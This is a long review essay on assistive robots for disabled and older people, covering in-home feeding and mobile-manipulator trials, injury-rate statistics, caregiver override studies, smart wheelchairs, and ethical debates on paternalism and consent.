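Jenamani and colleagues did the scoring themselves, and at least one mark looks harsh. They deny Nanavati's robot credit for detecting that a user has finished a bite, although they write that all three systems can do this. Unlike FEAST, Nanavati's robot also lets users switch between saved scenes, such as bed and wheelchair, and move the arm's waiting positions themselves. Ko depended on adjustable waiting positions at every meal, but with FEAST a researcher has to set them.

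### Six meals in two homes

In January 2025, Whitneck and Howe each ate three meals at home with FEAST: one alone, one in front of the television and one with a companion. Each had a practice meal first. Howe's meal with a companion was a protein shake, his usual lunch. At the other five meals, the robot picked up food on 106 of 122 attempts and delivered it on 70 of 76. Researchers intervened 18 times and answered 20 questions. Many of these questions could have gone to the robot, but the page for asking it was not always available during the meal.

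Both users rated the robot above their professional caregivers for control and independence. They also found that it took little effort to use, although Whitneck's last meal was harder than the one before because the countdown distracted her.

Whitneck had asked the robot to bring everything as close as possible, but the software would not let the fork stop closer than 7 centimetres from her mouth. She needed it closer, so a researcher intervened and lowered the limit to 6 centimetres. The engineers' estimate had not suited her body, which is a good argument for fitting some limits to each user during setup, with a therapist or technician present, and locking them afterwards.

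The arm also fell twice while Howe was using it. One fall came just after it had given him a drink, and the other ended a meal that is not counted among the six. The researchers suspected a drop in voltage and tested the system thoroughly before continuing. They report that the robot "remained safe", but limits on what a user may request cannot prevent a power fault. The soft fork and the utensil holder, which breaks apart under excessive force, offer some protection because they don't depend on the software.

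*WAFFLE* later tested one of FEAST's hardest decisions, when to offer the next bite, in the homes of two people who had used the robot before. It used wearable sensors to predict when each person was ready and let them set how assertively the robot acted on those predictions. One person tried only the least assertive of the five levels and kept it. The other tried three levels and chose the most assertive.

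### The therapist's test

An occupational therapist who had not helped build FEAST made up ten situations, such as a user who can't open their mouth wide or who wants to finish quickly. The therapist made 13 requests for changes, asked the robot two questions, and preferred the personalized robot to the default one in all ten situations. Researchers intervened twice.

The therapist gave full marks for success in every situation, including the one where the software refused to bring the cloth to 3 centimetres. The robot had accepted a vaguer request to come as close as possible, so a refusal may not ruin the experience if the user can still get part of what they want. But the therapist was imagining these needs, and someone who can't lean forward might have been less satisfied with a cloth that stopped short. The therapist had also read the categories of request from the design study before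 inventing the situations, which makes it less surprising that the robot could handle them.

### Longer stays with mobile robots

A mobile manipulator can do tasks that a feeding arm can't, such as fetching a blanket. Much of the published experience of living with one comes from Henry Evans. In *Towards Assistive Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2016), he used a head tracker and a mouse button at his home in California to make a robot in Georgia feed yogurt to a non-disabled person. He told the researchers afterwards that "it is ready for field testing!" *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* describes the week he spent with a robot at home later that year.

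*Independence in the Home* (Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in August 2023 in which Evans had a Stretch robot for another seven days. He steered it by moving his head while wearing a motion sensor. At his suggestion, the researchers attached the sensor to a chin strap, which stayed in place during spasms. He could tilt his head only 17 degrees to each side, so they had him nod and turn his head instead. Head movements of less than 10 degrees did nothing, so he could stop the robot by returning his head to its starting position. The researchers revised his mouse-click commands twice during the week in response to his comments. He got faster at the tasks he repeated, such as pulling down a blanket, wiping his face with a tissue and throwing the tissue away. Help with lining up the gripper saved him time and effort, and he still felt in control.

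Evans had already had a Stretch at home, and by the end of that stay he was using it to scratch his head, feed himself and bring his wife, Jane, poems he had written, according to the University of Illinois. *Robots for Humanity* describes another deployment of a Stretch in the Evans home by Ranganeni, Nguyen and colleagues, also in the summer of 2023. The group had previously tested different layouts for the robot's controls. UW CREATE (2024), an accessibility research centre, reports that no single layout suited everyone and that people drove the robot better with one they had customized.

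Eating with a feeding robot can be very slow. Nanavati and colleagues list an earlier trial in which one person had to steer a mobile robot themselves and ate ten bites, at an average of five and a half minutes each.

The twelve-day trial in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* shows that a more unusual control method can require a lot of support. The researchers spent the first five days adapting the muscle-signal controls to the user, then kept the set-up fixed for seven days while he did things such as drinking, opening doors and positioning a tablet to photograph an aquarium. The software ignored uncertain signals and moved the robot only when at least 6 of 11 successive readings agreed. This added a delay of up to 0.44 seconds but made unintended movements rare. The sensors still shifted on his arms, and a researcher typically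 had to retrain the software twice a day. A family would need that retraining to be automatic or very simple.

Stretch has become more expensive. Nanavati and colleagues put the price of an earlier version, used in a 2021 feeding study, at about $17,950. Hello Robot's *Stretch 4* (2026) prices the new model at $29,950 and describes pilots in which people with quadriplegia used a phone to control the robot to fetch drinks, close blinds and feed themselves. Hello Robot counts more than a thousand people in 23 countries who have used Stretch for any purpose since 2020. The Robot Report describes a select group of early adopters, including Evans, who try the robot in their own lives. Another early adopter is Keith Platt, who became quadriplegic in 2021. According to AIChief, he invested in the company after bringing a Stretch into his home, and he now sits on its board.

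Wheels still limit these robots mostly to level floors. *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) proposes a four-legged assistant that could also go outdoors. It also notes that there is still little research on mobile manipulators as assistive devices.

### Who used the robots, and for how long

Ko, Whitneck and Howe helped design the robots they tested at home and co-authored the papers about them. Henry and Jane Evans are co-authors of *Robots for Humanity*. Such users are good at finding faults and inventing solutions, as Ko's single-button approach shows, but they know more about the robots than an ordinary buyer and probably have more patience. Jenamani and colleagues acknowledge that the effort ratings might be worse for people who hadn't worked on FEAST.

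Researchers were also present throughout. They cut Ko's food, set up the robot and took test bites before each meal. Carnegie Mellon University's *SCS Researchers Learn Much From In-Home Test of Adaptive Robot Interface* reports that two researchers lived in the house during Evans's week in 2023. Having researchers there to repair a robot can make it look better, but their presence can also hide a benefit. Ko said that if nobody had been waiting for him, he would have taken a bite, worked for half an hour and then taken another. His trial may therefore have underestimated how useful the robot would be for eating while working.

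Five days is also too short to observe even the first-year peak in abandonment. Ko already expected to use the robot for only some meals, since it couldn't manage foods he likes, such as ramen. If he later used it only for pizza on Fridays, a survey might count him as either a satisfied user or someone who had mostly given up on it.

### How many safe meals would be enough

Neither feeding team reports an injury, but 22 meals can't establish that injuries are rare. Suppose the probability of a serious injury is p at every meal, and one meal doesn't affect the next. The probability of getting through n meals without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

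(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 22 meals it gives 3/22, or about 14%, and the exact equation gives 13%. The trials therefore can't rule out a serious injury rate of one in every eight meals. The robots' design makes it almost certain that the true risk is far lower, but 22 meals are too few to show that.

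The table shows how many injury-free meals it would take to support stronger claims, assuming each user eats two meals a day with the robot.

| Claim about serious injuries | Injury-free meals needed | Time with 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 meals | 300 | 1.5 days |
| Fewer than one per user per year | 2,190 | 11 days |
| Fewer than one per user in ten years | 21,900 | 16 weeks |
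| Fewer than one a year among 1,000 users | 2,190,000 | 30 years |

A university laboratory could perhaps reach the first row with a few users and several months. Reaching the third would take a company with a substantial customer base. No trial before sale could reach the last, so a maker would have to rely on engineering tests and on monitoring robots already in homes. Counting bites instead of meals would make n larger but wouldn't help much, because the risk per bite would then have to be added up over the 20 or 30 bites in a meal.

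Near misses provide information sooner than injuries do. FEAST's falls happened twice in ten meals, counting the practice and unfinished ones, so the rule of three doesn't apply to them. The emergency stop failed on one of the few occasions when anyone needed it. Either fault could contribute to an injury, and a maker would probably learn more from a log of such events over a few hundred meals than from the absence of injuries.

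Personalization makes it harder to estimate risk by counting safe meals, because the rule assumes the same risk at every meal. Whitneck leaned towards a metal fork, while Howe took food inside his mouth from a silicone one, so a thousand safe meals like hers would provide little evidence about the risk to him. The researchers also changed Nanavati's robot twice during the six campus meals, so even those meals didn't all test the same machine. A force limit or emergency stop that is identical in every home is easier to assess, because every user's meals add to the evidence about it.

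## Studies of what caregivers want and when they override users

In the home trials, researchers cut the food, positioned the robot and restarted its software. Once companies sell such robots, caregivers will do most of this work, and setting up the robot every day will give them a good deal of control over it. Caregivers also know things that sensors may miss, such as that a user has trouble swallowing when tired or says yes to any question too long to follow.

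Caregivers have interests of their own too. A daughter who has to lift her father off the floor shares the consequences of the risks he takes, and a nurse may have to answer for an accident she didn't cause. Workload also shapes what caregivers want from robots. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports two surveys by a South Korean university institute. In one, 115 nursing-home workers rated moving residents as their heaviest burden, at 72.3 out of 100, and demand for robots was also highest for that work. In the other, 104 people over 65 living in the community most often wanted safety checks while they used the bathroom or bathed (32.7%). But 31.7% worried about a robot touching their body, which a robot that moves people has to do, and 29.8% worried that fewer people would visit them. The two groups came from different settings, so the surveys don't show that residents disagree with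 their own caregivers.

### A robot that fetches residents for therapy

In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked several groups in one Swiss nursing home about the same planned robot. It would find a resident, remind them of a therapy appointment, walk with them to the therapy room and hand them over to the therapist.

The participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, they said what mattered in each of the robot's tasks. They then picked the three most important of 14 values printed on cards, such as privacy, safety and calmness. The researchers also held a focus group with staff and another with three residents, who watched a real robot demonstrate parts of the job. From their analysis, the researchers identified 22 values. Participants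 mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, meaning attention to each resident's needs and preferences.

The groups agreed on a lot, including that the robot should be calm and polite. They disagreed mainly about situations where a resident might say no or want to keep something private.

| Situation | Residents | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| A resident refuses therapy | The resident decides | The resident decides, but the robot should try persuasion first |
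| A resident wants to walk back alone | Some wanted this option | Caregivers: some residents should not be allowed to |
| The robot makes conversation | It may draw on their hobbies and past jobs | Relatives: it should have no information about the family |
| A resident feels unwell | One expected conversations with the robot to stay confidential | Caregivers: staff should be told |

Caregivers most clearly wanted to override users on the walk back to the room. One caregiver said that some residents can't judge the danger, and that staff then can't find them. Searching for a resident also takes staff away from everyone else, so the objection is partly about workload. The residents' reasons are worth knowing before anyone overrules them. One resident didn't want to tell the robot where to go, and another didn't want to burden it. The second reason sounds more like a misunderstanding than a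 wish to walk alone, and a brief explanation might clear it up.

Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot negotiate, accept the resident's decision and then notify staff, who can step in if necessary. This is a reasonable compromise, but a resident who refuses the robot and is then visited by a nurse may feel that the refusal didn't count. Oddly, under their proposals the robot would report a refusal of therapy automatically but ask for consent before telling staff that a resident felt unwell, which is usually more urgent. The difference may be defensible, since the therapist would soon notice the resident's absence anyway.

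The study included five residents from one home, so it can identify disagreements but not show how common they are. A member of the care staff also sat in on the residents' focus group, which could have discouraged complaints about staff.

People who provide care sometimes disagree with each other too. Zhong and Schmiedel describe earlier research in which caregivers and medical staff considered a robot that films an older person in the bathroom to detect falls, and what should happen if the person asks it to stop. The medical staff worried about dignity and wanted to respect the request, while the caregivers thought watching was part of their duty. The designers responded with software that analyses the person's joint positions and doesn't store the camera images. This removes some of the conflict without overruling either group, though a person who doesn't want a robot in the bathroom at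 all would still object.

### Users and professionals design different robots

Disagreement can start earlier, over what the robot is for. Jayaraman, Cruz-Sandoval and colleagues (2024) describe two design projects in *What a healthcare worker wants, what a disabled person needs*. They presented the work at a workshop whose organisers point out in *Assistive Applications, Accessibility, and Disability Ethics in HRI* (Allen, Aronson and colleagues, 2024) that disabled people often have less power than the clinicians or caregivers around them.

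In the first project, thirteen people in the United States and Mexico designed robots to support people with cognitive impairments. Three had mild cognitive impairment, two had dementia and eight were professionals who care for older people. The participants with impairments wanted an active robot that would help them learn new things, remember what they enjoyed and work through problems. One said, "The machine shouldn't think for me", and wanted help making decisions instead. The professionals imagined a robot that would keep people company, remind them about pills and bedtime, and call the family if someone wandered off.

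One robot could do everything on both lists. But if a care home buys the robot and a nurse sets it up, the pill reminders will probably be working long before the conversations about underground trains that one user wanted.

The second project concerned people with cancer in hospital emergency departments. Nine health workers designed a robot that would check on patients' pain at regular intervals, because staff struggle to return to each patient in a busy department. The two patients who took part said their pain had been well managed and saw no need for such a robot. They wanted technology that would deliver supplies, speak up for patients and make nurses' work more efficient.

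The study by Jayaraman and colleagues is weak evidence that patients don't want pain checks. They recruited nine patients over a year, and only two completed the study, partly because the others were too ill or had to travel for treatment. The seven who dropped out may well have had more pain than the two who stayed.

The health workers tried to imagine what patients needed, and the patients tried to help the health workers. Jayaraman and colleagues warn that such well-meant ideas may not match what the other group needs. The same warning applies to any caregiver who fills in a robot's settings for the user. Both groups in each project agreed that the robot should suit the individual, but that agreement doesn't settle whose idea of the individual the robot should follow.

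### Robots that report or refuse

Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, address overriding users more directly. They and their partners ran 21 focus groups with 123 people in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Each group consisted of either older people, relatives and friends who cared for an older person, or paid caregivers. All the groups discussed the same four stories about a mobile robot in an older person's home.

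In one story, Marie, 78, has leg ulcers and ignores the robot's prompts to get up and walk. She tells her nurse that she is moving more, but the robot's records could show otherwise. In another, Nina, 70, has been rude to her daughter and her cleaners since her stroke, and her robot refuses to help until she says please. In a third, Louis, 75, falls about once a week and usually gets up again, but he won't let the robot alert his family. After one fall he lay on the floor for several hours and developed an infection, and his daughters-in-law had to look after him for several days. They now want the robot to report every fall and to block the gambling site where he plays poker.

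Participants generally disliked the idea of a robot withholding help. They worried, for instance, that Marie could become dehydrated if the robot insisted she fetch her own drinks. They accepted encouragement, but thought it had to stop at some point. A human caregiver gets tired and can usually tell when persuasion is pointless, while a robot can repeat itself all day. Some participants saw this persistence as an advantage, and others thought it could wear a person down.

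They were much more willing to let the robot report a fall. The prevailing view in every group was that it should call for help if Louis couldn't get up, even against his wishes. Many favoured a compromise in which he could choose, within narrow limits, how long the robot waited and perhaps whom it called, but could not turn the alert off. Like the maker's cap on Helen's feeding arm, this sets a fixed limit and allows some choice within it.

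Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Louis falls 52 times a year and gets up within ten minutes on all but two occasions. An immediate alert would bring his family round 52 times, 50 of them unnecessarily. With a ten-minute delay they would come twice, which would save them work and meet most of his objection that they would come rushing round whenever he fell. But he would spend ten more minutes on the floor in the two serious cases, which could matter a great deal if he had hit his head. A robot could reduce that risk by speaking to him as soon as he fell and calling at once if he didn't respond.

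Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, analysed what the same groups said about caregivers' own interests. Some participants thought that relatives who cooked, cleaned and nursed Louis could fairly expect something in return. One paid caregiver in Draper and Sorell's account would have told Louis that the alert was "the bare minimum" for continued support at home. Louis could still say no, so this isn't strictly an override, but he would lose the help that lets him live there, and his caregivers may therefore get their way without needing a password.

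Participants also disagreed about which caregiver should decide. The daughters-in-law had taken away Louis's walking sticks to make him use a frame, and many participants thought this should have been a medical decision. Several thought his sons should deal with him, even though their wives did much of the caring. Some suspected that the family wanted to stop the poker to protect an inheritance, while others pointed out that his debts could become the family's problem. A menu option labelled "caregiver" doesn't specify which of these people gets the login. Somebody has to decide that, and the user might not choose the person who does the most work.

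A robot can also report on caregivers. Some paid caregivers feared that the robot would monitor them, and one said someone could program it "to turn against me". A log of changes to the settings on Helen's arm would also record what Martin does in his own home, and he might reasonably want to know who could read it.

These focus groups are large for this kind of research, but they were not a neutral test of which values people hold. Draper and Sorell had already argued that self-determination should normally take priority. They wrote the stories around six values they had chosen and then looked for those values in the transcripts, so it isn't very surprising that they found no important new ones. The project's robot was also meant for people who could still think clearly, so the groups' strong support for letting Louis decide most things for himself may not apply to someone with dementia.

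### Wheelchairs for people with dementia

A powered wheelchair is heavy enough to injure someone, and driving one safely takes attention and judgement. *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment* (Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues, 2016) cites estimates that 60% to 80% of people in long-term care have dementia. Therapists have to weigh these residents' need to get about against the danger to them and to others, and often decide against a powered chair, overriding the user before there are any settings to choose. Residents who can't push a manual chair then have to wait for staff to move them.

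Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether such residents would accept a chair that limited its driver. Ten people aged 62 to 98, all with mild to moderate cognitive impairment, took part at three care homes in British Columbia. Three already drove powered chairs, and five had been turned down for one.

The chair only appeared to be intelligent. A researcher with a game controller walked nearby and overrode the driver when necessary, so that the team could try out different kinds of help without first building them. There were three versions:

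- The stopping chair slowed down within 60 centimetres of an obstacle and stopped at 30. The driver then had to find a way round.
- The steering chair turned away from obstacles by itself, usually without slowing, and gave spoken directions when the driver went off the route.
- The automatic chair did all the driving, but the resident could stop it by pulling back on the joystick or telling the researcher.

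The top speed was 0.3 metres per second, roughly a quarter of normal walking pace. At that speed a 60-metre corridor takes more than three minutes, but a driver 60 centimetres from a wall has two seconds before hitting it. Each resident did five tasks, such as using a lift and parking under a table, three times with each of the three versions, for a total of 45 runs per resident. Residents ranked the versions after each task, which gave 50 rankings in all.

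| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | No clear preference | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering or stopping | 56% | 18% | 26% | 2.14 (1.31 to 3.52) |
| Steering or automatic | 52% | 34% | 14% | 1.79 (1.09 to 2.93) |
| Automatic or stopping | 52% | 36% | 12% | 1.20 (0.72 to 1.98) |

Residents preferred the steering chair to both others, and these differences were statistically significant. The evidence is a little weaker than the intervals suggest because the 50 rankings came from only ten people. A human drove the automatic chair, so it probably performed better than a truly automatic one would have at the time.

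The residents' comments help explain the rankings. One man said the stopping chair was "not really doing much to help", because it left him to find the free space by trial and error. The automatic chair made some people anxious, and a few shouted or waved as it took them towards a table. One woman often fell asleep in it and worried that she would forget how to drive, while another would happily have used it all day. A man with Parkinson's disease wanted the automatic version when his symptoms were bad and wanted to drive himself the rest of the time, so a single setting chosen by a therapist at an assessment would have suited him only some of the time.

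None of the three versions relied on advice alone, but an earlier Toronto trial suggests how well that would work. Its chair used a camera to stop before obstacles and then played a prompt such as "try turning left". Five care-home residents enrolled and two finished, each driving an obstacle course five times with the system and five times without it. One followed 76% of the prompts and the other 56%. Both had fewer collisions in the area the camera covered. One driver's success rate rose from 10% to 100% on right turns but fell slightly on left turns. Some collisions still happened because the camera couldn't see to the sides or behind. With only two drivers, these figures are rough, but a chair that only gave advice would have had no other way to prevent a collision when a driver ignored a prompt.

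Advice can also be unwelcome when it is correct. One man in British Columbia objected to the spoken directions because he didn't want to go that way. Another resident wanted the chair to go where she wanted "even if it was the wrong thing", as long as nobody got hurt. The stopping chair largely fits her preference, since it restricts how close the driver gets to a wall but not which corridor they take.

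Viswanathan and colleagues did not count collisions without assistance, because therapists had refused the participants powered chairs and it would have been dangerous to let them drive an ordinary one. They also describe a test of another chair, which gently pulls the driver back towards a chosen path. Its five drivers, aged 16 to 48, had cerebral palsy or a brain injury, and all had been excluded from powered chairs. The system enabled all five to drive independently for the first time, and they had fewer collisions.

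A fixed safety limit adds to what residents can do when a therapist has refused them a powered chair, because they would not be allowed an unrestricted one. The stopping rule keeps them from driving fast near obstacles, but they can go to lunch, or visit a friend at the other end of the building, without waiting for someone to push. Helen, in contrast, would have a feeding arm with or without the maker's speed cap, so the cap takes something away from her at every meal.

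The argument works only for residents who would otherwise be barred from driving. If a care home fitted the same limits to every chair, good drivers would lose speed and gain very little. The most experienced driver in the British Columbia study said the system made no difference to his driving and that he wouldn't use it. The argument also fails if the manager still refuses to let residents drive a chair that avoids walls.

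A chair that never came within 30 centimetres of anything could not park at a dining table, so the researchers let it continue very slowly after stopping when the task required it. The steering and automatic chairs also need a destination, which the researchers set in the experiment. Viswanathan and colleagues propose a future interface that would let the driver, the clinician or both set it. If only the clinician can use it, the same steering that helps a woman get up the hill to see her friend could take her back to her room against her wishes.

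### A "yes or no" robot in New Hampshire

Brenda Marquis, who is 59 and uses a motorized wheelchair, looks after her husband Brian, also 59, who has a brain injury and dementia. She couldn't find enough home-care workers, so she wrote to a robotics professor at the University of New Hampshire to ask about robotic dogs. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) reports that the couple instead got a wheeled robot, a Stretch 4, which they call Robbie. The university's laboratory runs the pilot with funding from the National Institute on Aging.

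Several times a day, the robot rolls into the living room and prompts Brian to do things such as exercise, eat lunch or drink water. Before a workout, it asks whether he wants to exercise now and tells him to answer yes or no. In the exchange ABC News describes, he says yes, and the robot's screen switches from a face to an exercise video.

It was Brian's wife, Brenda, who went looking for this robot, and a laboratory supplied it. The list of prompts probably came from them too, since Brenda knows when he ought to eat and the laboratory's staff know what the robot can do. Brian's control comes from the robot's question, and how much he has depends on what the robot does after he says no. If it goes back to its charger, his refusal stands. If it returns every ten minutes, he may end up exercising just to get rid of it. If it tells Brenda, she has to persuade him, which is part of the work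 she wanted help with.

The right response to a refusal probably differs between tasks. Missing one workout does little harm, but refusing water all day could put Brian in hospital. A robot could accept any "no" about exercise, and for drinks, tell Brenda only after he has missed several. Dementia complicates this, because a "no" might mean that Brian didn't follow the question or believes he has already eaten. His "yes" could be just as unreliable, but nobody is likely to check it.

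Momotaz Begum, the professor who answered Brenda's email, says she is trying to reduce the burden on caregivers, which is a good aim, especially when the caregiver is disabled herself. But a researcher who measured success by Brenda's workload would count it as an improvement if Brian complied more often, whether or not he wanted to exercise. Trials of such robots in dementia care should therefore record how many tasks people complete, how often they decline, and what happens when they do.

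### Four roles for a caregiver

These studies describe or imply four ways to combine a caregiver's instructions with the user's. The four ways lead to different results when Helen wants her feeding arm's approach speed raised from 5 to 10 centimetres per second and Martin wants it cut to 2.5.

| Martin's role | What he can do | Speed at the next meal |
|---|---|---|
| Installer | Choose the starting settings, which Helen can then change | 10 |
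| Adviser | Give his opinion | 10, unless he persuades her |
| Co-decider | Propose changes, which need both people's agreement | 5 |
| Holder of a veto | Block Helen's changes | 5 |

An installer has more power than the table suggests. In the experiment by Collier and colleagues, most people left the control dial where it started, so Martin's first choice might last for years. The installer may also decide which settings the user can access. Somebody had programmed Nina's robot to insist on politeness, and she had to demand that they change it back. If the installer is a therapist who leaves after an hour, the settings will also stay the same as the user's body changes.

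Making the caregiver an adviser comes closest to what every group in the Swiss nursing home accepted when a resident refused therapy. Advice fails if it never ends or if the user can't weigh it, as caregivers feared was true of residents who wanted to walk back alone. A therapist in that home said staff always try to motivate residents at least twice, and that the hard part is recognising when there is no chance of persuading them. A robot that can't recognise this could at least limit the number of reminders it gives.

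Under co-decision, which sounds the fairest, a deadlock leaves the previous setting in place. Helen and Martin would stay at 5 centimetres per second, which would only be annoying, since neither wants that speed. But if Helen's swallowing got worse and she refused smaller bites, the old bite size would remain after it had become dangerous. Caregivers may also have more power than the user. Louis's caregivers could threaten to stop helping him, and he had no comparable threat to make. A couple also can't decide together while one of them is at work.

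A veto protects the user from a dangerous change, but it tends to be overused. Martin may have to watch Helen get hurt if he wrongly allows something, while she suffers most of the consequences if he wrongly forbids it. A careful person in his position will therefore tend to forbid too much, as may have happened with some of the residents who were refused powered chairs. The user may respond by giving up the device. One paid caregiver in Jenkins and Draper's analysis had seen children force things on their parents, who ended up using nothing at all. The survey by Yang and colleagues also suggests that people lose much of their sense of agency when a third party has control, unless they trust that person.

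A veto over one movement is much easier to accept than a veto over a setting. If Martin thinks Helen is starting to choke, he should be able to stop the arm at once, and a mistake would delay her by a few seconds. If he blocks a faster speed, she loses time at every meal until he changes his mind. A maker could make a veto over a setting expire after a week unless a therapist confirmed it, so that Martin could raise a concern but not decide alone. These studies can't show whether he should be able to overrule her even for that week when she thinks clearly and accepts the risk, because that is a moral question.

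## Ethical arguments about paternalism, risk and consent

If Martin blocks the faster speed for Helen's own good, he is acting paternalistically. Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices, without their consent, to benefit them. Almost everyone accepts it for an unconscious patient, but disputes about assistive robots are usually about people who are awake, have understood the question and have said no.

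### The charge of ableist paternalism

Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024), in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, argue that disabled people get far more paternalistic interference than they need. They define ableist paternalism as well-meant interference based only on someone's disability. It includes unwanted help, treating adults like children, and dismissing people's decisions on the assumption that they don't know what they want. Designers who see disability as a defect for technology to fix are more likely to build that assumption into a robot, which then acts on it in the user's home. Ghosh and colleagues call this "robot-mediated" paternalism because a robot has no intentions and any criticism has to include its designers.

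The main example is María, a fictional older woman who lives alone. A stroke has impaired her memory, vision and balance, but she refuses a visiting nurse and a move to assisted living. Her son Matthew lives several hours away and fears a second stroke. He offers her a social robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts. María thinks she can look after herself and dislikes the idea of a robot reporting to her son.

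If Matthew imposes the robot on María, its mere presence is paternalistic. Every alert it sends without her consent is also paternalistic. These are separate wrongs, so María could welcome the robot for its reminders and still have grounds to object to the first alert she didn't consent to. A setup screen that treats accepting the robot as consent to everything it does would not capture this distinction.

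Ghosh and colleagues propose looking for paternalism in the balance of power between the people involved, in the design process, and in the robot's interactions with the user. In María's case, Matthew may be paying for the robot, and a designer may have decided that its purpose is to reassure relatives. Making the alerts more polite would not change either fact.

The example is better evidence of paternalism than of ableism, because a second stroke is a real medical danger and Matthew could fear it without thinking less of disabled people. Ghosh and colleagues leave open whether he is prejudiced and what should happen if he and María can't agree. They recommend shared decision-making, but its effect depends on whether the robot is already in María's home. If both must agree before it arrives, María can keep it out. Once it is there, Matthew can keep the alerts going if both must agree to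 stop them.

Their definition of robot-mediated paternalism is also very broad. It covers actions meant to benefit a user who doesn't know what the actions are for, which could include a force limit that Helen has never heard of. But a maker who sets the same limit for every buyer isn't judging Helen's competence, just as a kettle maker who adds an automatic shut-off isn't judging the competence of each owner. The charge of paternalism is much stronger against a robot that physically removes unhealthy food, an example from a poster by Ghosh and colleagues, because most non-disabled adults would return such a robot.

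### Dignity of risk

People in this debate have long compared the risks that disabled and non-disabled people are allowed to take. Perske (1972) did so after a study tour of Denmark and Sweden, in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, whose title uses the term of its time for people with intellectual disabilities. He argued that shielding people from all ordinary risk damages their dignity and development and makes them look less capable to others.

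In one of his examples, some local governments required a two-storey house to have an outside fire escape, special exits and special wiring if a small group of people with intellectual disabilities moved in, but not if a professional's family of the same size did.

He also visited factories and workshops where people with intellectual disabilities ran punch presses and saws. In Örebro, 15 deaf adolescents and young men operated heavy lathes. Their foreman explained that other workers can hear when a machine is about to break, so he taught these men to watch for the signs instead.

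Perske concluded that "there can be a dehumanizing indignity in safety", but he wanted people to have only a "fair and prudent share" of risk, suited to their abilities. Somebody has to judge what is prudent, and in his examples it is mostly the staff. The leaders of Stockholm youth clubs, for instance, might take members on an outing and then arrange to be "called away", leaving the members to manage alone. If the members didn't know this was a lesson, it was also paternalism by Ghosh's definition, although it pushed them towards risk.

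Perske's evidence consists of a visitor's observations. He reports no injury rates, only that the workers mostly worked safely, as their foremen expected them to. His essay makes a good case that overprotection has drawbacks, but a maker can't use it to choose a speed cap.

*dignity of risk* (2011), a post on a healthcare ethics blog, applies the idea to eating. A young adult with a developmental disability and spasticity might choke, but he takes great pleasure in his meals. According to the post, clinicians and family members have to ask how much risk is acceptable, and they should ask the young man first.

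### Supported decision-making

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities guarantees disabled people equal recognition before the law. The UN committee that monitors the convention interprets this as a right to supported decision-making, in which other people help someone reach a decision but don't make it for them. UN News (2014) reports that the committee applies this right to people with cognitive impairments, even when others believe they know the person's "best interests".

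The CRPD Committee's *General comment No. 1* (2014) rejects substitute decision-making, which includes any system that removes a person's legal capacity, even for a single decision, and any in which someone else can appoint a decision-maker against the person's will. The committee still holds this position. A compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025) includes the committee's recommendation that North Korea abolish guardianship and all forms of substituted decision-making.

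The committee's reasoning suggests useful questions about Martin's password, even though Article 12 places duties on states and the password isn't a guardianship order. Did Helen choose Martin as the person who can change her settings, and can she remove him? When he changes a setting, is he following her wishes or his own idea of what is good for her?

The robot could provide some of the support. For someone with memory problems, it could offer two options at a time, wait longer for an answer and explain what it is about to do. María might also want someone she trusts to explain how likely a second stroke is and how an alert could help. That person would then have to accept her answer, which may be difficult for Matthew.

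### The case for overriding the user

The best arguments for overriding users, such as the one based on the duty of care, don't assume that disabled people are incompetent. If María has a second stroke, she may be unable to call for help, and a delay in treatment could leave her with permanent brain damage or kill her. That would also destroy the self-determination her defenders want to protect. Ghosh and colleagues partly accept this argument. They say good care can sometimes involve overriding a decision, as when caregivers have to intervene for the safety of someone with dementia.

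María's defenders can reply that a duty to care for her doesn't give Matthew the right to decide what her life is for. She may prefer a somewhat shorter life without surveillance. The harm done by protecting her is also easier to overlook than the harm of a fall, because a fall leads to a hospital record, while nobody records that she felt watched in her own kitchen for five years.

Andriella and colleagues discuss a similar conflict between needs and preferences, in which a user with diabetes wants to eat a lot of popsicles. They propose that users, medical experts and ethicists work out in advance how a robot should respond, and they warn that users will feel controlled by a robot that keeps overriding them. But a person with diabetes who can walk to the freezer doesn't need anyone's permission to eat a popsicle. If the user understands the danger, a robot that refuses to fetch one is enforcing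 a diet that most other adults could ignore.

A user's choice is harder to defend when their capacity to decide varies. On a bad evening, María might forget an explanation before she can weigh it, so her refusal may not reflect what she wants. A single assessment that declared her capable or incapable would be wrong some of the time. The UN committee also objects that states often use such assessments to deny people basic rights, including the rights to vote and marry.

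María could instead decide on a good day what the robot should do on a bad one. For example, she might forbid routine alerts but allow one if she hasn't moved or answered for 15 minutes. If she then told the robot not to call, it would have to follow either her earlier instruction or her present one. For a missed walk, it should normally follow her present wish. For a suspected stroke, there is a stronger case for following the earlier instruction, because she gave it for exactly that situation. If someone has never been able to give such an instruction, their supporters would have to decide based on what the person seems to enjoy, resist or ask for.

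*Dignity of risk* treats suicidal intent as a harder case than choking. One reason is that the wish to die may pass, while acting on it can't be undone. This can justify temporary interference even with someone who usually makes their own decisions, but it doesn't justify treating every risky request as a sign of despair.

The maker, by contrast, can argue for a fixed speed limit. It can foresee that a higher speed will injure some of its customers. It also can't tell whether Helen, a hurried relative or a voice-recognition error raised the speed, and a fixed limit applies in all three cases.

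A user's signature on a form wouldn't remove the maker's duties under product law, and it might not settle who was to blame for an injury. Andriella and colleagues ask whether responsibility should fall on the developer, the provider, individual engineering teams or users who adjusted the robot. They conclude that the answer will probably depend on the case and the country.

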